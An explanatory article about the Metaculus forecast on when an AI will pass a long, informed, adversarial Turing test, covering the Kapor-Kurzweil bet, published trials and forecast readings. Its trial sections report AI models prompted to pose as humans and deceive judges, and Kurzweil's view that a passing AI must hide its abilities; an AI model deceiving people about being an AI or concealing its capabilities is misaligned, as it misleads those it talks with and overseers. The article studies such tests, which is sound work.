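# The Metaculus question on when an AI will pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test

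## The Long Bet and the origin of the question

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is a forecasting question about the date on which an AI will first pass a demanding version of the Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with an AI and with people and try to tell which is the AI. In this version, the conversation lasts at least two hours, everyone involved knows current AI and its weaknesses well, and all the human participants want the AI to lose. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, wrote the question and modelled it loosely on a famous 2002 wager. The question opened on 19 July 2022, with a closing date of 1 January 2100.

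Metaculus is a website whose users forecast future events for points and reputation rather than money. On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates, higher where the event seems more likely. Metaculus averages the latest curve from each user, giving more weight to recent ones, to produce the community forecast. Three dates summarise this forecast. A quarter of the probability falls before the lower quartile, half before the median and three quarters before the upper quartile.

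Averaging users' probability curves is different from averaging their dates. Suppose three users have equal weight, and two put nearly all their probability on 2028 while the third puts nearly all of it on 2045. The median is in 2028, because about two thirds of the combined probability is there, but the upper quartile is in 2045. A wide gap between the quartiles can therefore come from users who are each unsure, or from confident users who disagree.

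### Turing's game

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the test in a 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He began with a parlour game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and an interrogator puts written questions to both. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place. Nobody knew how to settle the question "Can machines think?", but the game gave people a test they could try. People remember the game, but most of the paper, as The New Atlantis recounts, explains what a digital computer is and answers nine objections to the idea that one could think.

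Turing left most of the practical details open, including how long a serious test should last and how expert the judges should be, so it is hard to know what a claim to have "passed the Turing test" means. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Later readers have often mistaken this forecast for a pass mark.

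### The wager and the arguments behind it

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil tried to supply the details in 2002, when they bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had already predicted in a 1999 book that a machine would pass by then. Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong.

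The wager was the first on Long Bets, a registry for long-range predictions run by the non-profit Long Now Foundation. Both parties to a bet there must put up equal sums, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, a critical review of the registry, so each man's share of the stake is $10,000. Nobody else can join a bet or take it at different odds, so the Long Bet records what two people thought in 2002, and its odds cannot change as AI improves.

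*Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) starts from the breadth of the test, in which a judge may ask about anything in human experience, real or imagined, and may jump between subjects by analogy and metaphor. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since he thought both were essentially tests of recalling facts. Impersonating a person seemed to him a different kind of task. He argued that people have bodies, perceive and act on their surroundings, have feelings that shape what they can think, and are conscious. In his view a computer has none of this, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about things people learn only by living as humans.

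Kurzweil expected machines to gain knowledge by reading human literature. Kapor replied, in his most specific claim, that people learn mainly by experience and that most of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words, so a machine could not learn it from books. He also cautioned that researchers had promised too much after the early successes of the 1950s and again with the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules in a narrow field and broke down outside it. He considered the idea of the brain as a computer one more metaphor that people had stretched too far.

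In the statements he and Kapor posted with the bet, Kurzweil argued that written language can express the whole of human thought, so no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test before a competent judge. To predict when a machine would pass, he considered hardware and software separately. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 operations per second. He called this estimate conservatively high and expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. He conceded that the software would be harder, and expected it to come from reverse engineering the brain, region by region, with scanners whose resolution was improving exponentially. Machines built on the principles learned this way would then need an education, part of which they could get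 by reading everything on the web.

Kurzweil answered Kapor most directly in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002). He wrote that machines will have bodies too, real or virtual, and that emotion, though the most complex thing the brain does, is still a brain function that engineers can study. He argued that a machine only has to act as if it is conscious, because the test measures only performance. He thought Kapor's point about experience was the strongest objection, and answered that machines would learn from dealing with people as well as from books. He also granted that an AI would have to invent a human past and defend it under questioning, which is harder than recalling a real one. It would need to surpass ordinary human intelligence to pass for human, and he wrote that he was betting it would.

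Later developments have counted against both arguments. Kurzweil rested the software half of his case on brain scanning, but the large language models that now hold fluent conversations did not come from it. They came largely from training on enormous quantities of text, the method Kapor expected to fail. Evidently, much of what people know from experience gets into what they write. The two still disagree about whether enough of it does for a machine to withstand two hours with a determined judge.

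### How the bet defines a pass

Kurzweil drew up the rules in consultation with Kapor, and the rules appeared in April 2002 as *A Wager on the Turing Test*. A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil or his nominee takes one seat, Kapor or his nominee takes another, and these two choose a third member who holds a middle position. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation chooses the third member.

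The committee then picks three judges and three confederates. The confederates, called "foils" in the wager, are human participants who try to convince the judges that they are human. The judges must not know the confederates, personally or by reputation. The judges and confederates must all be unenhanced humans by the standards of 2001, with no help from machine intelligence inside or outside their heads, so a confederate cannot consult a chatbot. The fourth candidate is the computer, which may use any technology except biological neurons.

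Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text message, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The candidates may lie about their lives. Afterwards, each judge declares each candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if at least two of the three judges declare it human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three confederates.

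An invented set of rankings shows how the second condition works:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Confederate 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Confederate 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Confederate 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Judge A has correctly identified the computer. If B and C took it for a person, it passes, because two judges called it human and its median of 3 is higher than those of two confederates. If all three judges had called it human but ranked it last, its median would be 1, lower than every confederate's, and it would fail. The ranking condition thus rules out a machine that the judges accept as a rather odd human. But if the judges could not tell the computer from the confederates and ranked all four at random, it would meet this condition somewhat more than half the time, since it only needs to finish in the top two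 of four and ties count in its favour.

These 24 hours make up one trial, and a session consists of at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews. The published rules do not specify whether a computer must pass every trial in a session or only one. The committee decides this when it writes the detailed procedures. It may also correct rules that prove inconsistent, unfair or unworkable if the two men are not available to do so. The committee appoints the judges on its "best judgment", and the rules do not require them to have any particular knowledge, including of AI.

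### Where the bet stands

Kurzweil, his representative, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation may call a session early. A committee member who does so must find the money for it, and the Foundation need not run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has called one. A trial that someone else runs under other rules does not decide the bet.

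Kurzweil has held to that even when a looser reading would have favoured him. In 2014 a contest organiser announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot reported that Kurzweil rejected the claim, although he stood to win the bet if it held. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the program lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He expected many dubious claims before a real pass.

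Ten years later, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) kept to 2029 and called the rules of the bet "much more difficult than other interpretations" of the test. He also extended his earlier point about surpassing humans, arguing that to pass, an AI will have to hide much of what it can do, because a machine that instantly solved any mathematical problem would give itself away. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (June 2024), he saw no reason to change the forecast but said that a pass would probably come sooner.

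Kurzweil's statements since then concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, more than the bet. On the Moonshots podcast in January 2026, he repeated his 2029 date for AGI. He expected that systems in 2026 would remind people of AGI without convincing them, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. That September he still expected AGI around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on the Hungarian site itmania.hu. Kapor appears to have published nothing about the bet in these years.

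### From the bet to the Metaculus question

Barnett's first question on the subject, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (Barnett, 2020), opened on Metaculus on 3 May 2020 and asked users to forecast the outcome of the wager. They could assign it any probability and revise their forecasts as often as they liked, which Long Bets does not allow. But because the question adopted the bet's terms, the answer depends on the committee and its sessions as well as on the machines. The answer can also only be yes or no, so a forecaster who thinks that an AI will pass in 2031 gives the same low probability as one who thinks that none ever will.

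He also wrote a question asking when developers would first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. The Turing test was one of its four requirements. A single, unified system had to pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants could exchange images and audio files as well as text. It also had to assemble a complicated scale model of a car from human-readable instructions, average at least 90 per cent on questions across a broad set of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

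This definition of the Turing test was loose. "Adversarial" meant that the judges were instructed to ask difficult questions and unmask the computer. The definition didn't require them to know anything about AI or specify how many of them the machine had to fool. The other three requirements were also a problem, because the question couldn't resolve until all of them were met. Even if a system fooled every judge, the question would stay open until a robot had built the car.

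In 2022 Barnett described that definition as out of date and offered the new question as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI. He dropped the robot, the exam and the programming problems, and kept the two-hour length, which the Long Bet had also used. He added expert judges, expert confederates and a numerical threshold for a pass. Unlike the bet, the question has no standing committee or deadline. Anyone may run the test, in almost any format, and Metaculus administrators decide whether it counts.

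## What counts as a pass, and how published trials compare

Barnett defined each term in the question's title. A Turing test is any trial in which an AI is instructed to pretend to be a human participant and judges are instructed to tell it apart from the human confederates. The trial may use any format or medium, including text, voice or video, as long as it allows natural language.

The test is long if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every judge and confederate has an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human. Judges and confederates should all understand that they lose together if the AI passes, which excludes confederates who talk like a chatbot for fun. *The Turing Test is More Relevant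 Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that some players did this in "Human or Not?", an online guessing game with more than 1.5 million players.

Barnett's two-hour condition doesn't specify whether each judge must talk with the AI for two hours or whether all the conversations together must total two hours. Twelve judges who each talked with it for ten minutes, one after another, would arguably satisfy the condition, though they would learn much less than one judge with two hours.

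The question resolves on the date someone first publishes a credible document showing that an AI passed such a test, even if the trial took place months earlier. Metaculus administrators judge whether the test was well designed and met the criteria. They also try to exclude tests that involved cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. A company's test of its own model might be excluded as a conflict of interest.

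### The pass mark in numbers

An AI passes if at least 50 per cent of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the confederates. The judges don't have to give scores, as long as their verdicts imply such a rating. In Barnett's example, which has five confederates, the AI passes if at least half of the judges name one of the humans as their best guess for the impostor.

With five confederates, 20 per cent is one person. A panel of ten judges would pass the AI if five of them ranked it above at least one human, even if the other five correctly ranked it last.

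If the judges cannot tell the AI from the humans and rank the six candidates at random, each judge has a 5/6 chance of placing the AI above at least one human and a 1/6 chance of placing it last. The AI fails only if more than half of the judges place it last, so it would still pass if exactly half did, which is three times the rate expected from guessing.

The test is much harder with one human confederate. Half of the judges must then pick the AI over the only human, and even a perfect imitation would have just a 50% chance of this with each judge. With an odd number of judges, it would fail the test half the time by chance. The organiser therefore controls much of the difficulty by choosing the number of confederates.

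The 20 per cent figure is also in some doubt. The forecasting group Samotsvety adapted the question in January 2023 and required the AI to beat at least a third of the confederates. Samotsvety gave no reason for the different fraction, and the rest of its pass rule closely follows Barnett's. The group may have changed the number, or Metaculus may have edited the question after Barnett quoted it. Barnett's example fits only the 20 per cent figure, because a judge who names a human as the impostor has placed the AI above one confederate in five, which is less than a third.

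| Confederates | Must beat, at 20 per cent | Chance per judge if ranked at random | Must beat, at one third | Chance per judge if ranked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 1 | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 4 | 64% |

With three confederates or fewer, the two versions are identical. With ten, the AI must beat twice as many people under Samotsvety's version.

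### Stricter or looser than the Long Bet

The Long Bet has a higher pass mark. Besides its ranking condition, *A Wager on the Turing Test* requires two of the three judges to declare the computer human, and the Metaculus question does not. Under the Metaculus rules, a judge who is certain that the AI is a machine can still help it pass by ranking an unconvincing human below it.

Suppose that two judges rank the computer second from last and the third ranks it last. It passes under the Metaculus rule because two of the three judges placed it above a human. But it fails the bet if the same two confederates finished above it every time, because its median rank has to match or beat those of two humans and beats only one. With three judges and three confederates, any set of rankings that wins the bet also meets the Metaculus threshold. If all three judges ranked at random, the computer would meet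 that threshold about 84 per cent of the time.

On other points the Metaculus question asks more.

| Point | Metaculus question | Long Bet | Harder for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The AI only has to outrank some humans | Two of three judges must also call it human | Long Bet |
| Rank, with three confederates | Above one of them, for half the judges | Median at least equal to that of two of them | Long Bet |
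| Time | Two consecutive hours with the judges | Two hours with each judge | Long Bet, unless each judge gets two hours in both |
| Judges and confederates | All experts on AI and its failures | Whomever the committee thinks suitable | Metaculus question |
| Medium | Any that allows natural language | Text messages | Metaculus question, if the organiser adds sound or images |
| Software to help the judges | No rule | Forbidden | Metaculus question, if the organiser allows it |

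Barnett's terms don't settle whether a judge may use software to detect AI-written text, and this could matter a good deal. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various programs on transcripts from an earlier Turing test, in which they had to pick the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the people who had conducted those conversations. An expert judge with such a detector would be much harder to fool than one without.

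### Trials that reach the pass mark

As of December 2026, AI systems have reached the question's pass mark in published trials, but none of those trials appears to have been long or informed. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the best-known one, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, a judge had five minutes to text with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, and decide which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

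The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was prompted to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Llama 3.1 405B, with the same prompt, won 56 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and Llama 38 per cent, although both were still instructed to convince the judge that they were human. GPT-4o, also without a persona, won 21 per cent, slightly less than the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

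Each judge compared the AI with one human, so the relevant pass mark is 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 cleared it easily. Whether Llama passed depends on how researchers define a pass. The students picked Llama as the human 45 per cent of the time. That was a pass by Jones and Bergen's standard, which required only that a model's win rate not be significantly below half, but it is a fail under Barnett's rule.

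Rahimov and colleagues object to this design because participants switched between judging and answering over eight rounds, received no bonus for a correct verdict, and got worse at spotting the AI as they went on. Nearly a quarter took ELIZA for a person, and Rahimov and colleagues take this as a sign that something was wrong with the set-up. Jones and Bergen reply that many of those judges thought ELIZA was a person because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Both accounts could be true, and either way an expert should outperform these judges.

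### Longer conversations

Jones and Bergen then ran a version in which every game lasted fifteen minutes. The 205 participants, all online workers, exchanged nearly three times as many messages but were no better at identifying the human. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games. Llama won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

The longest trial comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected GPT-5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which has relatively little training data and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They gave the model the participants' description of the experiment and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. Thirty-six judges each questioned one person and the AI.

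In the final verdicts, 17 judges correctly chose the person and 16 chose the AI. The other three gave their choice the lowest confidence rating, so Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided. Accuracy was close to chance, so the model passed by their preregistered criterion. Barnett's rule would require 18 of the 36 judges to prefer the AI, so it would pass only if at least two of those three had chosen it.

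These games also tested respondents less thoroughly than their length suggests. Everyone played judge and respondent at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions. A two-hour game at that pace would meet the Metaculus question's length requirement without putting much pressure on the AI.

Other trials seem to suggest that longer conversations help the judge. Rahimov and colleagues describe one by Temtsin and colleagues in which judges could talk for as long as they liked and caught GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. They put this down to the longer conversations, but the model was also older and the set-up differed in other ways. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and how easily programs or people could identify the AI, though they had few very long conversations. More time gives a judge more chances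 to catch a contradiction, but it also lets the AI build up a more convincing character. Nobody has published a test long enough to show which effect is stronger over two hours.

### Judges and confederates who want the AI to lose

The confederates in most trials try to seem human but have little reason to try hard. Rahimov and colleagues gave them a reason by paying both judge and confederate a 50-cent bonus if the judge identified the AI. Participants came from an online marketplace for small tasks and received 50 cents for taking part. A short quiz removed people who had not read the instructions. Each judge then had five minutes with a person and an AI side by side.

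In the harder version of the test, 22 of 31 judges (71 per cent) caught the AI when it was prompted to act human. In a simpler version, where judges had two minutes with a single partner and no bonus, 18 of 41 (44 per cent) were right. Without the prompt, accuracy was 68 per cent in the simpler version and 93 per cent in the harder one.

This trial comes closer than the others to Barnett's definition of adversarial, but it is weak evidence about current AI because Rahimov and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. They also changed the payment, the length and the format together, so the improvement may come more from seeing a human and an AI side by side than from the payment.

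Results also depend on whether judges can question the AI themselves. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests across six language and vision tasks. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), found that language models came close to passing when judges only read finished conversations. When judges could choose the topics and question GPT-3.5 Turbo themselves, over as many as 20 exchanges, they identified it every time. That model is now several generations old, but the contrast supports Barnett's insistence on judges who actively try to expose the AI.

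### What an expert judge could exploit

None of the recent trials used only experts. The Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest that began in 1991, may have come closer. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post, its finals had four judges, who each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in each of four rounds. A program that fooled half the judges would have won the silver medal. The post describes the judges as experts, but Rahimov and colleagues mention complaints that the contest relied on untrained judges who made quick decisions. The contest ended in 2019, before programs like today's could enter, and the 2018 winner, Mitsuku, fell far short of the silver medal.

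It's unclear how much expertise would help. In Jones and Bergen's trials, people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. But self-reported knowledge among students and online workers is a poor guide to what a specialist could do, and the judges' tactics suggest they could have done much better. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen caution that the judges who used these two tactics may have been more skilful in general.

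The Finnish results are similar. Judges who relied on style, especially colloquial language, were wrong more often than right. Those who relied on what they knew about the abilities and limits of language models did better, though the effect was not quite statistically significant.

Kapor expected questions about lived experience to expose a machine. In Jones and Bergen's trials, such questions were among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about their experiences. A more specialised judge may be better at identifying a machine. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

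Experts also need the AI to fail reliably. A judge with two hours can ask the same question again in different words and compare the answers. But people also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so the judge has to find an error that no person would plausibly make.

Images may help judges identify the AI. Current models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. Speech may help too. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, human evaluators were right 73 per cent of the time. Barnett's terms allow an organiser to include pictures and sound but don't require either, so an AI could pass in a text-only test.

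## How the forecast has moved and how to read it

In autumn 2025, Metaculus users expected an AI to pass the test in spring 2029, with wide uncertainty on either side. Few dated readings of the community forecast survive, and all but one come from the second half of 2025.

| Date of reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 or earlier | Unknown | July 2028 | Unknown | Unknown |
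| 25 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 10 March 2029 | September 2033 | 174 |
| 19 September 2025 | 29 September 2026 | 11 April 2029 | December 2033 | 174 |
| 17 October 2025 | Unknown | 10 May 2029 | Unknown | 175 |
| 30 October 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 May 2029 | October 2033 | 175 |
| 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 May 2029 | October 2033 | 175 |

The July 2028 figure comes from *AGI When?*, a market on Manifold, where users bet play money on future events. The market's creator quoted the figure from Metaculus when the market opened, presumably from this question, which the market's description links to. Traders on the page were discussing OpenAI's o1 model, which came out in September 2024, so the market must have opened by that autumn.

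Between 25 August and 30 October 2025, the median forecast moved two months later. About as much time had passed, so the predicted date stayed roughly three and a half years away. The question gets few new forecasts, and Metaculus gives recent ones more weight, so a handful of updates could account for the whole shift. No source links the shift to an AI release.

No readings of the forecast appear to survive from 2022 or 2023, when forecasts about advanced AI were changing fastest. The forecast for Barnett's earlier question on general AI, which also requires a robot, moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which said the change was probably due to advances in language models. The Turing test forecast may have moved in the same direction, but the other question can't be used to estimate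 by how much.

There is no 2026 reading on record either. The blog post *Forecasting AGI* reports that the forecast for the general AI question was about mid-2030 in early 2025. On 20 June 2026, Metaculus showed February 2033. The forecast had moved later during a period of rapid AI progress, but forecasters could have become more pessimistic about the robot without changing their minds about conversation.

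All the lower-quartile dates in the table have now gone by. In late October 2025 the community forecast gave a one in four chance that an AI would pass by 9 November 2026, and no AI appears to have passed a qualifying test. If nothing else had changed, forecasters should have removed that quarter of the probability and scaled up the rest. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5 per cent chance of a pass. That is halfway between the old median and upper quartile, and straight-line interpolation between their dates puts it in July 2031.

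That calculation leaves out what forecasters learned about AI in the intervening year, much of which would support an earlier date. But it shows why the "May 2029" forecast, which dates from October 2025, shouldn't be treated as current.

### Two forecasts that seem to disagree

On 30 October 2025, the 525 forecasters on Barnett's question about the Long Bet gave a machine an 85 per cent chance of passing the bet's test before 2030. The 175 forecasters on the date question seemed much less sure that an AI would pass by then.

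Their median was 10 May 2029, and their curve reached 75 per cent only in October 2033. The end of 2029 is about 15 per cent of the way between those dates, so straight-line interpolation gives a probability of about 54 per cent by then. The real curve may have risen faster just after the median, which would add a few points. But it can't have reached 85 per cent by the end of 2029, because it was only at 75 per cent almost four years later.

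Manifold traders' estimates were closer to the lower figure. On 24 November 2025, the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?* showed two other Manifold markets on the bet, one at 52 per cent and one, with the same title as Barnett's question, at 55 per cent.

Differences in the terms could explain some of the gap between the two Metaculus forecasts. The bet's rules provide for a final session in 2029, so a machine that could pass would probably get the chance. The Metaculus date question depends on someone choosing to run a suitable test. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that a machine could pass by the end of 2029 and, if one could, a 64 per cent chance that someone would run and publish a qualifying test in time. Multiplying the two gives 54 per cent, which matches the forecast on the date question. The 64 per cent is invented to produce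 that match, but it isn't unreasonable.

The terms can't explain why Metaculus and Manifold users disagreed by 30 points about the same bet. The two sites have different users and combine their opinions differently. Metaculus averages forecasts, whereas a Manifold price depends on how much each trader is willing to stake. A trader who believes the true chance is 85 per cent can buy at 52, but may have to leave the play money there until 2029, which makes correcting the price less attractive. Even within Metaculus, the 175 people on the date question may be more sceptical than the 525 on the Long Bet question.

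Some of these forecasts are probably out of date. Another Metaculus question about AI, *When will an AI pass the laugh test?* (Anthony, 2019), shows how out of date forecasts can get. On 17 October 2025 its lower quartile was 20 December 2024, ten months in the past, although the question was still open. Some users may have thought an AI had already passed without anyone noticing, but more likely they had made their forecasts long before and never updated them. By 10 November, with only one more forecaster, the median had moved from 22 January to 30 March 2026.

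It's hard to say whether old forecasts make the median on the Turing test question too early or too late. Someone who expected a pass in 2025 and never updated their forecast makes it too early, while someone who forecast in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, may make it too late. On the Long Bet question, an old forecast is more likely to be too high if the user expected someone to have called an early session by now. This doesn't show that old forecasts caused the 85 per cent.

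The last possibility is that Kapor concedes without a test, which could settle the bet in Kurzweil's favour without the published trial that the date question requires. But a concession would also seem to count for Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which resolves yes if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil won. That market stood at only 60 per cent in July 2025. If a likely concession explained the 85 per cent on Metaculus, the Manifold market should have been high too.

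One Manifold trader suggested that Kurzweil might instead be the one to concede, because nobody would train an AI to lie well enough to pass, even if AIs were clever enough to do it.

The scheduled session and the different groups of forecasters probably explain most of the disagreement. Still, a 30-point gap on the same bet is a good reason not to take the month in "May 2029" seriously.

### What has to happen besides the AI being good enough

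An AI might be able to pass years before the question resolves, because resolution requires a published report. A developer has to provide a system that will pose as human, someone has to organise the trial, and experts have to take part.

Suppose an AI is good enough to pass at the start of 2027, and in each following year there is a 25 per cent chance that someone runs and publishes a qualifying test. The chance of a published pass would reach 50 per cent after about 2.4 years, so the median would be in late May 2029. A forecaster could therefore agree with the October 2025 median while expecting the ability to arrive more than two years earlier. If the yearly chance were 50 per cent instead, the median would be at the start of 2028.

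Several Manifold traders doubted that developers would cooperate. In early 2026, one sold their shares in *AGI When?* and called the market "fundamentally flawed". This trader expected companies to keep training their best models not to appear human, and thought it might be years before a less careful developer made one that could pass. Another wrote that no one would ever train an AI to lie to the extent required.

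The published trials make this seem too pessimistic. Jones and Bergen got GPT-4.5 to pass their test with a prompt, without retraining it, and in a Finnish trial GPT-5.2 wrote its own prompt. Anyone can also download an open model such as Llama and retrain it to imitate people.

The traders' argument is stronger when the judge is an expert with two hours. A prompt can give a model a new personality without removing all the habits it learned in training. One trader on *AGI When?* pointed out that an AI trained to avoid vulgarity or always tell the truth could be easy to identify, however intelligent it was. Another replied that an AGI could pass by definition. That reply assumes that an AI able to behave in the required way would also be willing to, and its training may make it unwilling.

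Finding someone to organise the test may be harder than finding a model that can pass it. If ten expert judges each spent two hours with an AI and two hours with each of five expert confederates, the judges would need 120 hours in total and the confederates another 100. Barnett's terms allow a smaller trial, but a convincing one would still need far more expert time than the five-minute studies did.

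An AI company could easily afford to run this test, but a test of its own model might not count. A university group would be more independent but would have more trouble paying the experts. Neither has an obvious reason to follow Barnett's definition, since a shorter trial with ordinary judges is cheaper and still gets attention.

One trader thought that no tests were planned, but another answered that Long Bets seemed committed to one in 2029. If the Long Bet committee chose AI experts as judges and confederates, its test could also meet the Metaculus terms. This possibility gives forecasters a reason to put extra probability around 2029, though a report on a test held late that year might not be published until 2030.

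### The Manifold market on the same kind of test

*AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test exists, and refers traders to both Barnett's question and the Long Bet for possible criteria. On a literal reading, nobody would have to run the test, so the market could resolve without waiting for a published trial. But traders have argued about whether someone must run it, and the market describes its criteria as a draft, so it isn't purely a forecast of ability either.

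Manifold's headline year is also easy to misread because it is a mean, whereas the Metaculus headline is a median. Manifold multiplies each year by its probability and adds the results. In this calculation, 2049 also stands for every later year and for the possibility that no AI will ever pass.

Suppose that traders gave a 60 per cent chance to 2028 and a 40 per cent chance to "2049 or later". The median would be 2028, but the mean would be 2036. Shifting 10 percentage points from 2028 to 2049 would make the mean about two years later and put the median on the boundary between the two answers. One trader noticed a similar gap in the real market. The headline was 2031, but the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62 per cent, so the median was in 2029 or earlier.

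| Date of reading | Mean year |
|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 2032 |
| 8 April 2025 | 2031 |
| May 2025 | 2034 |
| 7 March 2026 | 2036 or 2038 |

The last row has two values because two copies of the page from that day show different years. Another copy of the Manifold page, saved in May 2026, shows a mean of 2046, but it lacks comments that were already on the page in March, so the date of that reading is uncertain.

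A mean of 2046 is more likely to result from a thin market than from what traders believed. Such a belief would be remarkable, because if all the probability were on either 2028 or 2049, it would require an 86 per cent chance of 2049 or later. Around autumn 2024, one trader complained that a single person could move the expected year a long way if nobody else was ready to trade against them. At the time, 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044, which makes little sense as a belief about AI.

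After Jones and Bergen released their results in 2025, one Manifold trader bought shares in an early date, reasoning that a five-minute pass was strong evidence that a pass on the full test would come soon. Another, who had tried the test online, was less impressed by the human participants. The market's mean forecast was still 2031 a few days later and had risen to 2034 by May, so the trial didn't cause a lasting move towards earlier years.

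### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced much later dates. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. The writer Scott Alexander reported in his 2023 post *The Extinction Tournament* that the superforecasters expected an AI to pass a Turing test in 2060 and the experts in 2045.

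Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the tournament asked when a single AI system would meet all four of its requirements, not just when one would pass a Turing test. The system had to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of real-time play.

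The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 per cent range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, one year later than in Alexander's account, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered, and just nine of the experts specialised in AI.

Even so, the tournament offers a useful comparison with Metaculus. Hadshar judged the tournament's question harder than the Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI and easier than the one on general AI. When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians for those questions were 2028 and 2040. Metaculus users would presumably have given the tournament's question a date between those two. The superforecasters' date was at least twenty years later than that, so the two groups must have disagreed about AI itself. The tournament's teams knew about the disagreement, and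 some argued that Metaculus users were too optimistic about AI.

They also argued about whether making models larger would keep improving them. Those who expected a long wait thought developers might run short of training data or need new breakthroughs, and that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Others gave more weight to recent progress. Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates by 38 per cent, but the AI specialists' dates ended up 35 per cent further apart.

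The wording of a question also affected the answers. In a survey after the tournament, about 26 per cent of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a difference that two extra years can hardly explain. Since experienced forecasters answered two such similar questions so differently, it is less surprising that the Metaculus forecasts on the Long Bet and the Turing test are inconsistent.

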